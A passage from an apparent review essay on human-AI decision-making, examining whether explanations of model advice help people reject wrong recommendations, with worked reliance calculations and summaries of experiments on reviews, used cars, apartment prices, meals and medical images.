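Schemmer and colleagues tested this with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the model's verdict, and the others also saw the words that LIME identified as influencing it most. With these words highlighted, relative AI reliance rose from 29.59% to 38.87%, while relative self-reliance fell from 71.87% to 69.45%, which was not a statistically significant change. So the explanations made people more willing to be corrected. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people weren't just agreeing with the model more in general, since that would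 also have reduced self-reliance significantly. That conclusion seems too strong for one experiment of this size, because self-reliance did fall slightly and a study can easily miss a modest drop.

The researchers also chose reviews so that half of the model's verdicts were wrong, although it was right on 86% of reviews in general. This gave them plenty of mistakes to study, but it made keeping one's own answer when the model disagreed much more valuable than usual. At 86% accuracy, right advice is about six times as common as wrong advice, so people who refuse to switch in most of the cases where they should would lose a lot of accuracy.

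Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, ask whether people follow a model too often or follow it in the wrong cases. Their *reliance level* is how often a person goes with the model when the two disagree. Suppose the officer alone would be right on 70 of 100 applications and the model on 80. They agree on 70 applications, and are both right on 60 of these and both wrong on 10. Of the 30 on which they disagree, the model is right on 20 and the officer on 10. Suppose too that the files contain enough information to settle every disagreement. Four scores then matter:

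- Always following the model gets 80 right. This is the *rational baseline*, the best that anyone could do without looking at individual cases.
- Siding with whoever is right each time gets 60 + 20 + 10 = 90. This is the *rational benchmark*.
- The real officer follows the model in 21 of the 30 disagreements. It is right in 16 of these and wrong in 5, so he gets 60 + 16 + 5 = 81.
- An ideal chooser who also had to follow the model 21 times would pick the 20 cases where it is right and only one where it is wrong, and would get 60 + 20 + 9 = 89.

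The officer falls nine applications short of the benchmark. One of the nine is *reliance loss*, which comes from following the model 21 times instead of 20. The other eight are *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both figures by the ten applications that separate the benchmark from the baseline, giving losses of 0.1 and 0.8. A course that only taught this officer to trust the model less could recover at most one application in a hundred.

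Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with a model's help. People and the model together did better than either alone, but explanations brought no further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the model. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the model somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the gap between their performance and an ideal chooser's came from following the model on the wrong questions. The main estimate assumes an ideal chooser could have predicted every answer in the data, which is generous, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

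In this framework, the ideal chooser doesn't need explanations. She already has the facts of the case and both recommendations, and she knows how likely each recommendation is to be right in such a case. An explanation computed from the same facts and model can't add to that. Real people fall short of this ideal, so an explanation may still help them notice something they missed. Guo and colleagues (2025) tested an explanation designed to do this. It shows how the facts of a case contribute information that people's own judgements tend to miss. Combining it with an ordinary SHAP explanation reduced people's errors more than SHAP alone did.

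### Used cars

A reliance score can improve even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Participants had experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none were dealers or professional appraisers. Each judged 16 real listings with photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, a language model. Three car experts decided the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

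The model had assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both together. Everyone saw the overall verdict. Some people also saw the two separate verdicts, some saw a written explanation, and some saw everything. The score for appropriate reliance was the share of correct final decisions.

| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
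|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 67% |
| (Always following the advice) | 100% | 0% | 75% |

With the groups combined, people given explanations decided correctly about three percentage points more often than people without them, a difference that was barely statistically significant. They followed right advice more often, 74.6% of the time compared with 69.9%, but rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without explanations. That small drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. People made more correct decisions because they agreed more with a model that was usually right.

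Every group would have done better by accepting all the advice. When 75% of the advice is right, overriding it improves accuracy only if people are more than three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. People in these four groups were 1.3 to 1.6 times as likely. Nobody judged the cars without advice, so the experiment can't show whether the model helped them.

The separate verdicts had a clearer drawback. People who saw them followed right advice more often but rejected wrong advice less often, 35.8% of the time instead of 41.9%. Seeing the two verdicts agree swayed them. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the model was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no reason to trust it. The participants' assumption was understandable, because outside the laboratory two assessments based on different evidence often are more reliable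 when they agree. But on the same assumption, disagreement should have made them more careful, and it had no effect on their decisions.

### Is a good record enough?

If the bank's model is right 95% of the time and the officer knows nothing unusual about an application, the strategy-graded definition supports following the model. Some philosophers think this is enough, while others think a responsible decision-maker needs reasons that concern the particular case.

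In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend relying on a system's track record. Their theory, *computational reliabilism*, holds that people are justified in believing a system's result if the process behind it is reliable, meaning it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff can be justified in believing a dose is right even if none of them could follow the calculation.

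Reliability here involves more than a percentage on a test. Durán and Jongsma take over four kinds of evidence from earlier work on computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** they find out whether a result reflects something real or only a quirk of the model.
- **History:** they look at how well the methods used to build and run the system have worked before.
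- **Expert knowledge:** specialists assess the system and its results.

*From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, holds that occasional misclassifications don't undermine the justification as long as the system is reliable overall. A belief can therefore be justified but false, just as reliance judged by its strategy can be appropriate but end badly.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could do the same job. A doctor who looks at a heatmap or decision tree has to trust that it describes the opaque model correctly, and the program that produced it may be just as opaque as the model. This is a good argument against treating a SHAP chart as proof, but it doesn't apply to models people can read directly, such as the bank's one-line formula. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can give doctors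 a better working understanding of a system and help them justify their decisions.

The philosopher Alex London also puts accuracy first. *Putting explainable AI in context* recounts his argument that doctors often have only fragmentary knowledge of causes, so opaque models are not so different from ordinary medicine, and careful testing matters more than explanation. Medical history supports him. Doctors prescribed aspirin, like paracetamol, long before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, and could have explained to every patient that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this theory was false.

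London's critics answer that learned models pick up correlations rather than causes, which makes them dangerous if nobody can inspect them. Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that an interpretable model could in principle replace any opaque one, in which case doctors wouldn't have to choose between accuracy and explanation. London replies that interpretable models often take far longer to train. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out that doctors may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate one they can't understand. If doctors won't use the more accurate system, its accuracy doesn't help patients.

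A harder problem for reliabilism is that an AI system's track record can go out of date, whereas aspirin works the same way every year. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a system that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. When a scan is unclear, the system rightly favours a serious diagnosis for patients whose postcode is near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the system still favours the serious diagnosis, and some patients have operations they don't need.

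Defenders of reliabilism can reply that this calls for newer and more local testing. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that a cancer adviser, IBM's Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. But Véliz and colleagues doubt that ordinary checks would catch the problem, since an unnecessary operation is hard to recognise afterwards. They think detecting it would take a randomised trial. A local doctor might notice the problem sooner. She knows that the factory has closed, and if she also knew that the system used postcodes, she could work out which diagnoses to doubt. The system's record is a good reason to trust it with patients like those it was tested on. To tell whether this patient is like them, the doctor needs some knowledge of the particular case, and in this example part of that knowledge is about the model.

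Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a justified belief settles what to do. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can believe the prediction, but they still have to decide which risk is worse.

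Véliz and colleagues accept this distinction but think an opaque system can blur it. If such a system recommends chemotherapy, the recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient can find out what that judgement was. Durán and Jongsma think the problem in such cases is lack of choice, not opacity. They would have the system offer several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects, for doctor and patient to discuss. That would help, but if the system ranks the treatments, a patient who would rather have less pain than more time still needs to know how the system weighs one against the other.

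## The argument that understanding a model lets people judge its advice

If a doctor knows that an AI system uses patients' postcodes to diagnose cancer, and that a toxic factory in one area has closed, the doctor can work out which diagnoses to doubt. Fok and Weld say that a key motive for adding explanations to AI advice is the hope that they would let people do this routinely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) say that explanations should let people catch discriminatory reasons and obvious mistakes.

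Everyday experience supports the idea that knowing the reasons for a recommendation helps people judge it. Suppose a colleague advises a loan officer to refuse a loan and, when asked why, says the applicant's surname sounds dishonest. The officer will ignore the advice, even if he doesn't know whether she would repay. This makes the argument attractive, since people mostly want advice when they don't know the answer.

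The argument has five premises:

1. The explanation truly describes how the model reached its recommendation.
2. The user grasps the explanation.
3. The user has an independent idea of what good reasoning in this case looks like.
4. Bad reasoning goes with wrong answers, and good reasoning with right ones.
5. The user acts on what they notice.

If all five hold, explanations will lead people to reject wrong advice more often than right advice. In its strongest form, the argument only needs them to hold often enough for the user's rejections to meet the break-even condition. To refute it, a critic has to show that failures are common.

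### Faithful explanations and attentive users

Many explanations don't accurately describe how a model reached its answer. SHAP and LIME only approximate the process, and a chain of thought may be further off. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the written steps may not represent how the model arrived at its answer. Users often see only a summary of those steps by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing". A fault they find in the summary may not exist in the original steps.

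Faithfulness is probably not the main obstacle, though, because designers can get it by using a simple model like the bank's formula. According to Fok and Weld, studies have found that people's decisions do not differ significantly between using a model simple enough to read and using an opaque model with explanations added afterwards.

People also have to read the explanation. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of their explanations, and 87% of participants missed it. Those participants had little reason to look closely, though, because the case was easy and the model agreed with them. An officer who wants to understand the table of contributions can do so in a minute. But even if the explanation is faithful and the user understands it, the argument still needs its other three premises.

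### Knowing what good reasoning looks like

Chacha Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give the most precise account of what the user has to contribute. They distinguish three things that a person can understand well or badly:

- **The task decision boundary**, *f*, gives the right answer for every case. For the bank, *f*(*x*) is whether applicant *x* would repay.
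- **The model decision boundary**, *g*, gives the model's answer for every case. For the bank, this is the formula together with the cut-off of 50.
- **Model error**, *z*, is 1 for cases where *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) differ, and 0 for the rest.

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual software produce explanations from the model *g* and the facts of the case, without using the right answer. Chen and colleagues prove that such an explanation can help people predict the model's output if they haven't seen it. They also prove that once people have seen the output, the explanation can't by itself improve their idea of the right answer or of whether the model has made a mistake.

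The second result holds because, for a given case and model, the explanation would be the same whether the applicant was going to repay or default, so it adds no information about which will happen. Chen and colleagues also assume that the output is the best prediction the model can make, so the explanation cannot contain a better one. People with no ideas of their own about the task can therefore do no better than follow the advice. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between simulatability and error verifiability, its term for how much a justification helps users tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

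Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who doesn't understand human language and has to sort texts by topic. The explanation highlights the word "basketball", and the alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with the sports category, but it can't tell whether the connection makes sense. A loan officer would be in the same position if his table listed "feature 3" instead of late payments.

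Unlike the alien, most people have what Chen and colleagues call *intuitions* about the task. The term covers knowledge as well as hunches, and they allow that intuitions can be mistaken. Two kinds can expose an error. An intuition about *relevance* concerns which facts should count. For example, race should play no part in predicting whether someone will reoffend. An intuition about *mechanism* concerns how a fact should count. Most people would expect education to make reoffending less likely, so if a model predicts that someone will reoffend because they are well educated, something has probably gone wrong. The explanation shows what the model did, but users have to judge it against their own intuitions.

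The same team ran an experiment in which 242 people used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. A made-up model gave a prediction each time and highlighted one of the two facts as more important. For 106 participants, the labels read "feature A" and "feature B", which put them roughly in the alien's position. These participants agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the real labels.

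Seventy of the people who saw the real labels believed that income rises with both age and education, and that education matters more. When a prediction fitted these beliefs, they accepted it 90.71% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.57% of the time if it highlighted age, so a questionable explanation made them somewhat less likely to accept it. When the prediction went against their beliefs, they accepted it only 22% to 25% of the time, whichever fact the explanation highlighted. They seem to have judged the answer much more than the reasoning. The predictions were invented, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's decisions improved.

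One problem for this argument is that people who know little about a task can't judge the model's reasoning, while people who know a lot can often judge its answer without seeing the reasoning. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes both kinds of user. In the study, 26 people thought aloud as they made decisions with a model's help. One participant spent a long time on a chart of feature weights, said it "doesn't seem unbelievable to me", admitted to not knowing much about the occupation in question, and deferred to the model. Another knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored the prediction.

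Explanations should help most when users know what ought to count but don't know the answer. Fairly few users may be in that position. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), nine physicians answered quiz questions about medical images, each in their own specialty, and then looked for flaws in the rationales of GPT-4V, an early language model that could take images. Physicians who did better on the questions also found more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study had only nine participants, each with a different set of questions, but the result fits the idea that spotting bad reasoning takes much the same knowledge as finding the answer. The people who most need advice may therefore be the least able to judge it. *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and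 colleagues, 2025) found that when primary-care providers had help from a specialist glaucoma model, explanations added afterwards increased their over-reliance on its wrong recommendations.

Intuitions can also mislead. A model for detecting fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. Chacha Chen and colleagues explain that this worked because the fake reviews in the data came from people paid to write about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as the street or neighbourhood. Most people would call the word irrelevant, and Chen and colleagues use it as an example of a factor that people would object to. A user who trusted that intuition would have rejected good advice.

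### Plausible but wrong

Even a user with sound intuitions can catch a model's wrong answers by judging its reasoning only if those answers come with bad reasoning. Fok and Weld think they often don't. In their example of a recommendation that is *plausible but wrong*, a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise. The reviewer loves the special effects, finds the theme engaging and thinks the story is all right, but complains that the characters never develop and concludes that the film was terrible.

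Praise is the right sort of evidence for a positive review, and the highlights may accurately show what the model relied on. A user who compares them with their own idea of good reasoning will find nothing to object to. The model's mistake was giving too little weight to the rest of the text, and the user can discover this only by reading the whole review, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary. The loan table has the same weakness, since it leaves out the note in the file about the better-paid job.

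Longer explanations don't necessarily make mistakes easier to see. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. When the prompt asked for a complete explanation, the passage lowered accuracy from 62% to 49%. But with or without the passage, the final answer followed from the reasoning in about 85% of responses, and the models were equally likely to provide an explanation.

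These results partly support the argument, because the reasoning got worse along with the answers. The share of responses whose reasoning matched the worked solution fell from 58% to 46%. But the responses were about as coherent as before, so a reader would have needed to know some economics to notice the decline. Readers who can't check the answer may find the reasoning convincing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) simulated this situation in a user study and found that reasoning traces made people more likely to accept answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

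### Right for the wrong reason

A recommendation can also be right for the wrong reason. GPT-4V answered 81.6% of Jin and colleagues' 207 questions correctly, but the physicians found flaws in its rationales for 35.5% of those answers. In one case, it correctly identified malignant syphilis but missed that two lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause.

The same thing happens in mathematics. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of 117 correct answers to olympiad problems. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three small models and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of their correct answers, depending on the model. Stronger models may well do better, but a reader can't assume that their correct answers rest on sound reasoning.

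A user who rejects advice whenever the reasoning looks bad will lose some of these correct answers. In Valerie Chen and colleagues' study, for example, there were 95 cases where the model was right and the participant had also been right when working alone. After seeing the feature weights, participants switched to the wrong answer in six of them, mostly because they objected to some detail, such as the exact weight of one fact. Fok and Weld add that a user who doesn't reject advice for its bad reasoning still gains little, because the explanation is useless to them and they have to solve the problem from scratch.

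Flaws may still be informative, because wrong answers may contain many more of them. *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* suggests that they do. Health professionals compared GPT-4V's explanations with experts' explanations on 150 practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. On the 55 questions that GPT-4V got wrong, 47 votes went to the expert's explanation, none to the model's, and the rest were ties. On the 95 it got right, the vote was 19 to 15, with 61 ties. Explanation quality was therefore quite strongly related to correctness. However, the professionals could see from the expert's explanation what good reasoning on that question looked like, which users normally can't.

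### When the outcome is partly chance

Some wrong predictions involve no bad reasoning. Fok and Weld give the example of predicting whether someone who has committed a crime will commit another. Age and similar facts are related to the risk, but the outcome also depends on later events and circumstances that no file contains.

Suppose that of 100 people with the same age and record, 30 will reoffend. The best prediction for each of them is that they won't, and it will be wrong 30 times. The explanation is identical in all 100 cases, so even a judge who understands it fully can't use it to pick out the 30. In tasks like this, including lending, the model will make some errors that no explanation can help people detect.

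### What a visible flaw is worth

To see how much a flaw in an explanation should count against a recommendation, suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that a flaw is visible in 30% of the explanations for wrong recommendations and 5% of those for right ones.

| | Flaw visible | No flaw visible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | 45 | 855 | 900 |
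| **Advice is wrong** | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| **Total** | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

The flaw is six times as common with wrong advice as with right advice, which is below the break-even ratio of nine for a model this accurate. Of the 75 flawed explanations, 45 come with right advice, so advice with a flawed explanation is 60% likely to be right. With no other evidence, and if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the user should still follow it. Someone who rejected the advice every time they saw a flaw would get 855 + 30 = 885 decisions right, against 900 for someone who followed all the advice without looking at the explanations.

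Rejecting flawed advice would become the better policy if any one of these numbers changed enough:

- Flaws appear in fewer than 3.3% of explanations for right advice, instead of 5%.
- Flaws appear in more than 45% of explanations for wrong advice, instead of 30%.
- The model is right less than about 86% of the time, instead of 90%.

These aren't huge changes, so the argument could succeed with a somewhat less accurate model or with flaws that were a somewhat better sign of wrong advice. The gains would still be modest. Even if flaws appeared in only 1% of explanations for right advice, the user would reject 30 wrong recommendations and 9 right ones, and accuracy would rise from 90% to just 92.1%, because the explanations for the other 70 wrong recommendations would look fine.

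### Acting on a doubt

People who notice a problem with a model's explanation don't always reject its advice. Valerie Chen and colleagues had participants guess people's professions from biographies, then showed them a model's advice with the words that influenced it highlighted. The researchers recorded ten cases in which participants had been right on their own but followed wrong advice. In four of the ten, participants disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the advice anyway. Lack and colleagues describe a study in paediatric care in which some explanations contradicted known medical facts. Some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't".

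Giving the model the benefit of the doubt can be reasonable. In the calculation above, a user who sees a flaw and follows the advice anyway makes the better choice. "Chicago" also looked like a mistake and was a useful clue. But someone who always trusts the model despite a flaw will do so when the flaw is much more serious, and then the explanation can't protect them from bad advice. The argument holds only if users can tell how much a given flaw should matter, which takes some knowledge of how often the model is right and how often its good advice comes with bad explanations.

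### An artefact outside the lung

Understanding a model does sometimes let people judge its advice. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that classifies CT scans for lung cancer and highlights an artefact outside the lung as the basis for its diagnosis. An artefact is a mark in the image that doesn't correspond to anything in the patient's body.

If the highlighting is faithful, this case meets the other conditions unusually well. A doctor can take in a coloured patch at a glance. She already knows, before deciding whether the patient has cancer, that a mark outside the lung shouldn't count as evidence of lung cancer. If she doubts the model, she can disregard it and read the scan herself.

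The link between bad reasoning and wrong answers is weaker, but strong enough here. A diagnosis based on an artefact could still be correct by luck, or because the artefact happened to appear more often in scans of cancer patients. The doctor should therefore treat the model's output as no evidence, rather than as a sign that the patient is healthy. She can do so because she also has the scan. The user in the calculation had no other evidence, so rejecting a "yes" meant answering "no".

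Such cases are uncommon because the flaw has to be obvious to someone who hasn't yet worked out the answer. A model that does well in testing probably bases its answer on the lung most of the time. Its mistakes may well involve harmless spots that look like tumours, and the highlight will then fall where the doctor expects it. Loan files offer even fewer chances to catch an obvious error, since a bank normally gives its model only facts relevant to repayment.

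### Partial evidence and learning over time

Defenders of explanations can fairly reply that a flaw in an explanation may justify a closer look at the advice even when it doesn't justify rejecting it. In the calculation, the 75 cases with flawed explanations include 30 of the model's 100 mistakes, whereas 75 cases picked at random would include only seven or eight. If the user investigated all the cases with flawed explanations and got them right, accuracy would rise from 90% to 93%.

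A flaw in the explanation can also add to other reasons for doubt. Seeing the flaw lowers the odds that the advice is right from 9:1 to 3:2. Rejecting the advice then becomes the better choice if the user has a second, unrelated reason for doubt that is more than one and a half times as common with wrong advice as with right advice. The note about the better-paid job might not justify overruling a good model by itself, but it could when combined with a flaw in the explanation.

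On some tasks, explanations seem to help people both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. On questions from the American law school admission test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both figures were the highest of any kind of support in the study. These questions suit the argument because a careful reader can check each step of the explanation against the text of the question.

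Explanations may help more over many decisions than in any single one. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verification for an isolated decision, but they accept that faithful explanations may gradually give people a better idea of what a model can do. Explanations may also teach people about the task. Someone who works out why "Chicago" suggests a fake review has learned something about how people write fake reviews, and can use it on the next one. Chacha Chen and colleagues call this expanding a person's intuitions. Their own proof doesn't apply to it, because the proof covers what people can work out from one explanation with the intuitions they already have.

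Valerie Chen and colleagues saw some learning of this kind within a single session, when participants looked at two similar past cases instead of feature weights. One participant was inclined to think a biography described a psychologist, but then noticed that it mentioned an organisation that also appeared in one of the past biographies. The participant inferred that the organisation had something to do with teaching and switched to "teacher".

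Those past cases showed people's real professions as well as the model's predictions, whereas the list of past applicants in the loan example showed only the model's recommendations. These cases gave participants facts about the task, which feature weights computed from the model don't contain. Without such facts, seeing its predictions repeatedly mostly teaches people about the model. Chacha Chen and colleagues suggest that designers add these facts, for instance by telling users that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important factor.

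## Experiments on whether understanding a model improves judgment

Researchers can test whether understanding a model improves judgment by giving two groups of people the same advice from the model and showing only one group how it works. If understanding helps, that group should catch more of the model's mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments with 3,800 people. In three, people who saw how the model worked corrected its worst mistakes less than people who didn't.

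### Apartment prices

The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and asked them what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, its number of bathrooms and its distance from the subway. Everyone who had a model also saw the same prediction, and only the way the model appeared on the screen varied. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and people saw either its weights or just its prediction. The two-fact model was:

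price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

This is about as faithful as an explanation can be, because the formula is the model. It is also simpler than the bank's formula in the loan example.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then saw twelve new ones. About a fifth of them had no model, for comparison. The others guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

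The last two apartments were trick cases with more bathrooms than bedrooms, a combination the model could not treat as unusual. The researchers made up the final one, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, of which $700,000 is for the second and third bathrooms.

People who saw the two-fact formula were by far the best at guessing the model's predictions. Judging by the test statistics in the paper, their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than other people's. (A standard deviation measures how widely results vary from person to person. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.)

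This didn't lead them to follow the model more closely on the ten ordinary apartments. They stayed about as close to its predictions as people who had the eight-fact model with its weights hidden, differing by less than 0.1 standard deviations. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model alone was more accurate than the people using it.

For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who didn't, by about 0.19 standard deviations. The result was less clear for the other trap, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the weights made larger errors about its price, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's prediction, or further from it, than other people's. People with no model did better on this apartment than people with one.

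In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and strayed furthest from its good predictions. One weight lowered the predicted price for each additional room. This was a reasonable statistical adjustment because the model counted bedrooms separately, but it may well have looked like a mistake.

### Why seeing the formula made things worse

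New York apartment prices are unusual, so people from elsewhere might have had trouble judging them. The second experiment divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical American prices, and the gap on the three-bathroom apartment was, if anything, larger. The gap disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated all twelve prices before they heard that there was a model and could then revise their estimates.

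Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible explanations. One was *information overload*, since people busy with weights and sums may fail to notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. The other was *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number you already have in mind. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who understood the model had guessed high, while those who couldn't see the weights had often guessed lower because they wrongly assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. The lower guesses were better anchors for the final estimate.

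The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and tested whether a warning would help. All 800 participants had the two-fact model, and half of them saw its weights. Half of each group also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. The experiment used two trap apartments, the earlier one and an even stranger one that had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

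The table shows how much closer people stayed to the inflated price if they saw the weights. The gaps are in standard deviations, converted approximately from the paper's test statistics for this comparison.

| Experiment | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | 0.34 |
| 3. Own estimates first | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.37 (old trap), 0.35 (new trap) |
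| 4. Warning | 403 | 0.00 (old trap), 0.17 (new trap) |

Without the warning, people who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model than people who didn't, even though nobody had an earlier guess to anchor on. With the warning, this gap disappeared for the old trap. For the new trap, a gap about half as large remained, which could easily be chance in a group of 400 but could also be real. The warning improved people's estimates by about a third of a standard deviation on average, roughly as much as hiding the weights did.

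This fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it. The message told people exactly which facts to look at, and some may have taken it as a hint that the model was wrong. Either way, they didn't lack knowledge of the model. They had a faithful explanation and understood it well enough to predict the output. Most adults also know that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment, but people apparently didn't put these facts together when they judged the model's output.

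The researchers chose the traps by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue additional bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with an opaque model. So people looking for a failure pattern could find one in the formula, but seeing the formula didn't help people who were pricing one apartment after another.

A pilot for the third experiment suggests another way that knowing the formula can affect judgement. Participants gave a first estimate for each apartment before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-fact formula on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's, so they had probably begun to use its weights. This would help with ordinary apartments, where the model was better than they were, but would lead them to repeat the model's mistake on an apartment with three bathrooms.

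### Predicting a model and deciding with it

Researchers often test an explanation by asking people to predict the model's output from it. This test may favour the wrong explanations if people can predict a model well and still miss its mistakes. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave a reason to expect this problem. People have to study an explanation to predict the model's output, but they can ignore it when making a decision, and they tend to avoid mental effort when they can.

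The experiments used 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal and was right 75% of the time. The AI gave one of two explanations, either four pictures of meals it treated as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice.

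Buçinca and colleagues found that people predicted the AI's answers correctly 64% of the time with either explanation. But when people had to make the decision themselves and the AI was wrong, they got the answer right 63% of the time with the similar meals and only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could see the error by comparing the photograph with the four pictures of fries.

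Participants' opinions were no better a guide to which explanation helped people catch mistakes. Those who predicted the AI's answers mostly preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, while those who made decisions mostly preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though the lists left them worse at catching mistakes.

Explanations did help in this experiment. People who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the recommendation and 46% for people with no AI. Only 19 people saw the recommendation alone, but the researchers report that repeating both experiments gave the same main results. Accepting every recommendation would have given 75%. To beat that, people had to exceed a break-even ratio of three, as with the used cars, but they reached about 2.9 with the similar meals and 2.5 with the ingredient lists.

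Prediction is still worth measuring, because someone who can't predict a model even when given an explanation has probably not understood it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used prediction to test how faithful an explanation has to be. Their 200 participants looked at jagged lines and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. The class depended on one short stretch of the line, which had a peak for A or a dip for B. The rest of the line varied at random and had many other peaks and dips, so participants needed the explanation, a coloured band over the part that the AI had used. The band covered exactly the right stretch for some participants, but for others the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped that stretch by only 85%, 70% or 55%.

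| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |
| (Guessing) | 50% |

Faithfulness clearly mattered, since people with the two worst explanations did little better than guessing. The study was too small to settle whether reducing faithfulness from 100% to 85% made people perform worse. The estimated loss was 6.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

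Even with a perfectly faithful explanation, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases correctly, and many of the others performed close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could say what the AI was detecting. People also judged their own understanding poorly. Among those with the least faithful explanations, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

Baer and colleagues chose a task in which participants could not use prior knowledge, and their simulated AI never made a mistake. Their results therefore concern the first two premises of the argument, that the explanation is faithful and that the user understands it. Both can fail before the user starts judging the AI's advice.

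### When the person and the model are equally good

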